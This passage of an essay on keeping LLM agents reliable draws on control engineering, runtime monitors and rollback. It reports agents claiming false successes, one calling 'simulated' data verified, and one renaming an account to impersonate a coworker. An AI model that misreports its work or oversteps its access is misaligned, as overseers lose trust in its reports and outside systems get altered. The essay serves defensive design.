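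A much simpler program that learned from word frequencies scored about 0.83 on new tasks. People reviewing the 10% of runs that this program ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But its score fell to 0.70 or less when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It relied on wording typical of false successes in one line of business and could not check whether a refund existed. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the environment.

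The judges dated from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, because the transcripts often contained the evidence needed to judge correctly. However, no transcript can show that a supplier lost an order after confirming it.

A second reading can mislead the agent too. If the list of open orders also comes from a cache, a new order might not appear for several minutes, and the agent might place it again. Ordinary software prevents such duplicates by giving each request an identifier, so that the supplier's system can discard a repeat. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that an agent rewrites its request on each attempt, so an identifier calculated from the wording may not match. The harness could avoid this by assigning an identifier to the purchase before the first attempt.

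### Limiting what the agent can do

Some controllers perform well but are too complex for anyone to prove safe. The Simplex architecture lets engineers use such a controller by pairing it with a simpler one that they have proved safe. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Purdue University's lecture slides on that paper, *Using simplicity to control complexity*, give the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new primary controller and an older one based on the 747's.

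A decision module chooses between the two controllers. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), it switches to the simple controller if the complex one picks an action that would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the simple controller can't guarantee safety. Suppose the complex controller sets a tank's inlet valve every five minutes, and the level can rise by one percentage point a minute. The simple controller closes the valve, which takes two minutes. If the valve stays open for another five minutes and then closes, the level can rise by at most 7 points. The module can therefore accept any command when the level is at or below 93%. Above that, it must not let the valve stay open for another step.

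The module needs the true tank level but no information about how the complex controller works. If the gauge is stuck at 60%, the module will calculate a worst case of 67% at every step until the tank overflows. Simplex therefore protects against a bad controller, but the module needs its own sensor to protect against a bad gauge. The simple controller is easier to replace, and *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the need to prove it safe in advance by checking it during operation.

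Vyas and colleagues apply a similar division to chemical plants. A language model proposes how to recover from a fault but can't carry out the proposal itself. A separate program checks it first. Simple rules can confirm that the equipment exists and that the plant can move to the proposed state, while a simulation can also show that the cooling system would never reach the proposed temperature. If the program rejects a proposal, the model gets the reason and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, an engineered safety procedure takes over. The tutorial explains how to build such a system but gives no performance figures.

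A program could restrict the purchasing agent to approved suppliers and to 200 units per order. If the agent read a count of 0 when the shop had 500 umbrellas, the limit would keep the unneeded order to 200. The program would also need to limit the total ordered, because ten orders of 200 units would each be allowed under the first limit.

Restricting which files an agent can change is useful for the same reason. One of Wu's agents wrote a task-completion note in a file that the surrounding software used for control. The note switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a standard code, which another program removed before delivery, so the user got no replies for 13 hours. Wu's software now prevents agents from writing to such files.

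These limits provide a much weaker guarantee than Simplex does for a tank. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, also separates proposals from approval, but it explicitly doesn't inherit the formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which applies the idea to changes in cloud systems, distinguishes formal limits on a system's state from checks for mistakes of meaning, which remain probabilistic. For example, a program can prove that an order is for fewer than 200 umbrellas, but not that the shop needs them. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes adapting such methods to language models as an open question.

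Limits on actions also don't help when the agent fails to act. With the stale count of 47, the agent orders nothing, so there is no order to reject. A separate alarm could monitor the sales records. If umbrellas normally sell at five an hour, the chance of no sales in two hours is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000, so a gap that long would be strong evidence that the shelf is empty.

### Monitors that look for contrary evidence

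An independent monitor can also look for signs that an agent's beliefs are wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

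An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any of them fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next step but kept the mistaken belief, so it soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The 88% overstates how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the sample contains only failures. An agent that uses the evidence to correct itself is more likely to succeed, which would exclude its run from the sample. The annotation is another weakness, because a language model did it knowing that the runs had failed. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of them. Some disagreement is expected because the two labels have slightly different definitions.

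Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have detected 74% of the failures, but the estimate does not show whether a judge would have used that evidence. Advani's judges had much of the relevant evidence and still performed poorly. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, a judging model became useful only when it received extra counts from the service. A monitor probably needs some readings of its own in addition to the agent's transcript.

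The failures in Wu's study stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the output caught about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. The contrast is partly due to selection, since a fault that a test caught in time never became a silent failure. Still, people noticed problems that would be hard to test for, such as a digest that seemed shallow. The operator now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would. A language model that reviews the output daily has also found real faults, but it had two bugs of its own, one of which made it report a truncation that hadn't happened.

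A monitor can also fail together with the system it watches. When the program that relays Wu's messages went down for nine hours, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked one, another only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the program was working. Wu concluded that an alarm about a component must not depend on that component.

The same applies to people. At Buncefield, staff relied on the same stuck gauge as the alarms. If the shop's owner checks an inventory screen that uses the same cache before approving orders, the owner will also see 47 umbrellas.

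### What to do when a check fails

When an industrial controller loses a reading, it may continue for a while with the last good value. OPC UA has a code for this. OPC Labs' *UncertainNoCommunicationLastUsableValue Field* defines it as the last good value after communication with the source has failed. How long the value remains useful depends on how fast the real one can change. If a tank was 60% full when the signal failed and fills by at most one percentage point a minute, it will take at least 20 minutes to reach 80%. By then, the controller should have closed the inlet valve, which is a safe state for the tank. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so some of its systems have to keep working after a sensor fails.

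Similar reasoning works for stock if the count has a time stamp, so that the agent knows how old it is. Suppose the last good count was 47, the shop reorders below 20, and customers buy umbrellas at random at an average of five an hour. Three hours after the count, the chance that stock has fallen below 20 is about 0.2%. After five hours it is 30%. The agent could therefore rely on the count for about three hours.

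Abstaining is the agent's closest equivalent to shutting down. An engineer can choose a tank's safe state once, but an agent's safe choice depends on the task. An agent that declines to report a stock count usually does little harm, but one that declines to place an order can leave the shop with nothing to sell. An agent that abstains too often is also of little use. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, withheld most of its correct counts after Dip and colleagues told it to check them.

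The agent could also ask a person for help. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool interrupt a call to request more information from the user, and it recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. But at the illustrative rates used earlier for learned rules, three out of four warnings would be false, and a person who sees many false warnings may start to approve everything. Someone must also be responsible for answering. In 14 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody responded.

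Another option is to restore a copy of the agent's state saved before the error, as software often does. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had spread to information shared with other agents, which restoring one agent doesn't correct.

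In the larger of the two collections they studied, the typical error began 18% of the way through a run, so a copy saved halfway would often already contain it. An earlier copy doesn't help if the cause lies outside the agent. If the purchasing agent returns to the moment before its stock lookup, it will call the same cache and get 47 again. A restored agent might make a different choice by chance, since even fault-free runs often end differently, but it has lost any record of what went wrong, so the harness would have to add a note that the cache is unreliable.

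Restoring an agent doesn't undo its changes to the outside world either. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

In 92 of the 95 runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so 35 in 95 is probably optimistic for agents that buy things. To undo an order, the agent has to cancel it with the supplier, which may be impossible once the umbrellas have shipped.
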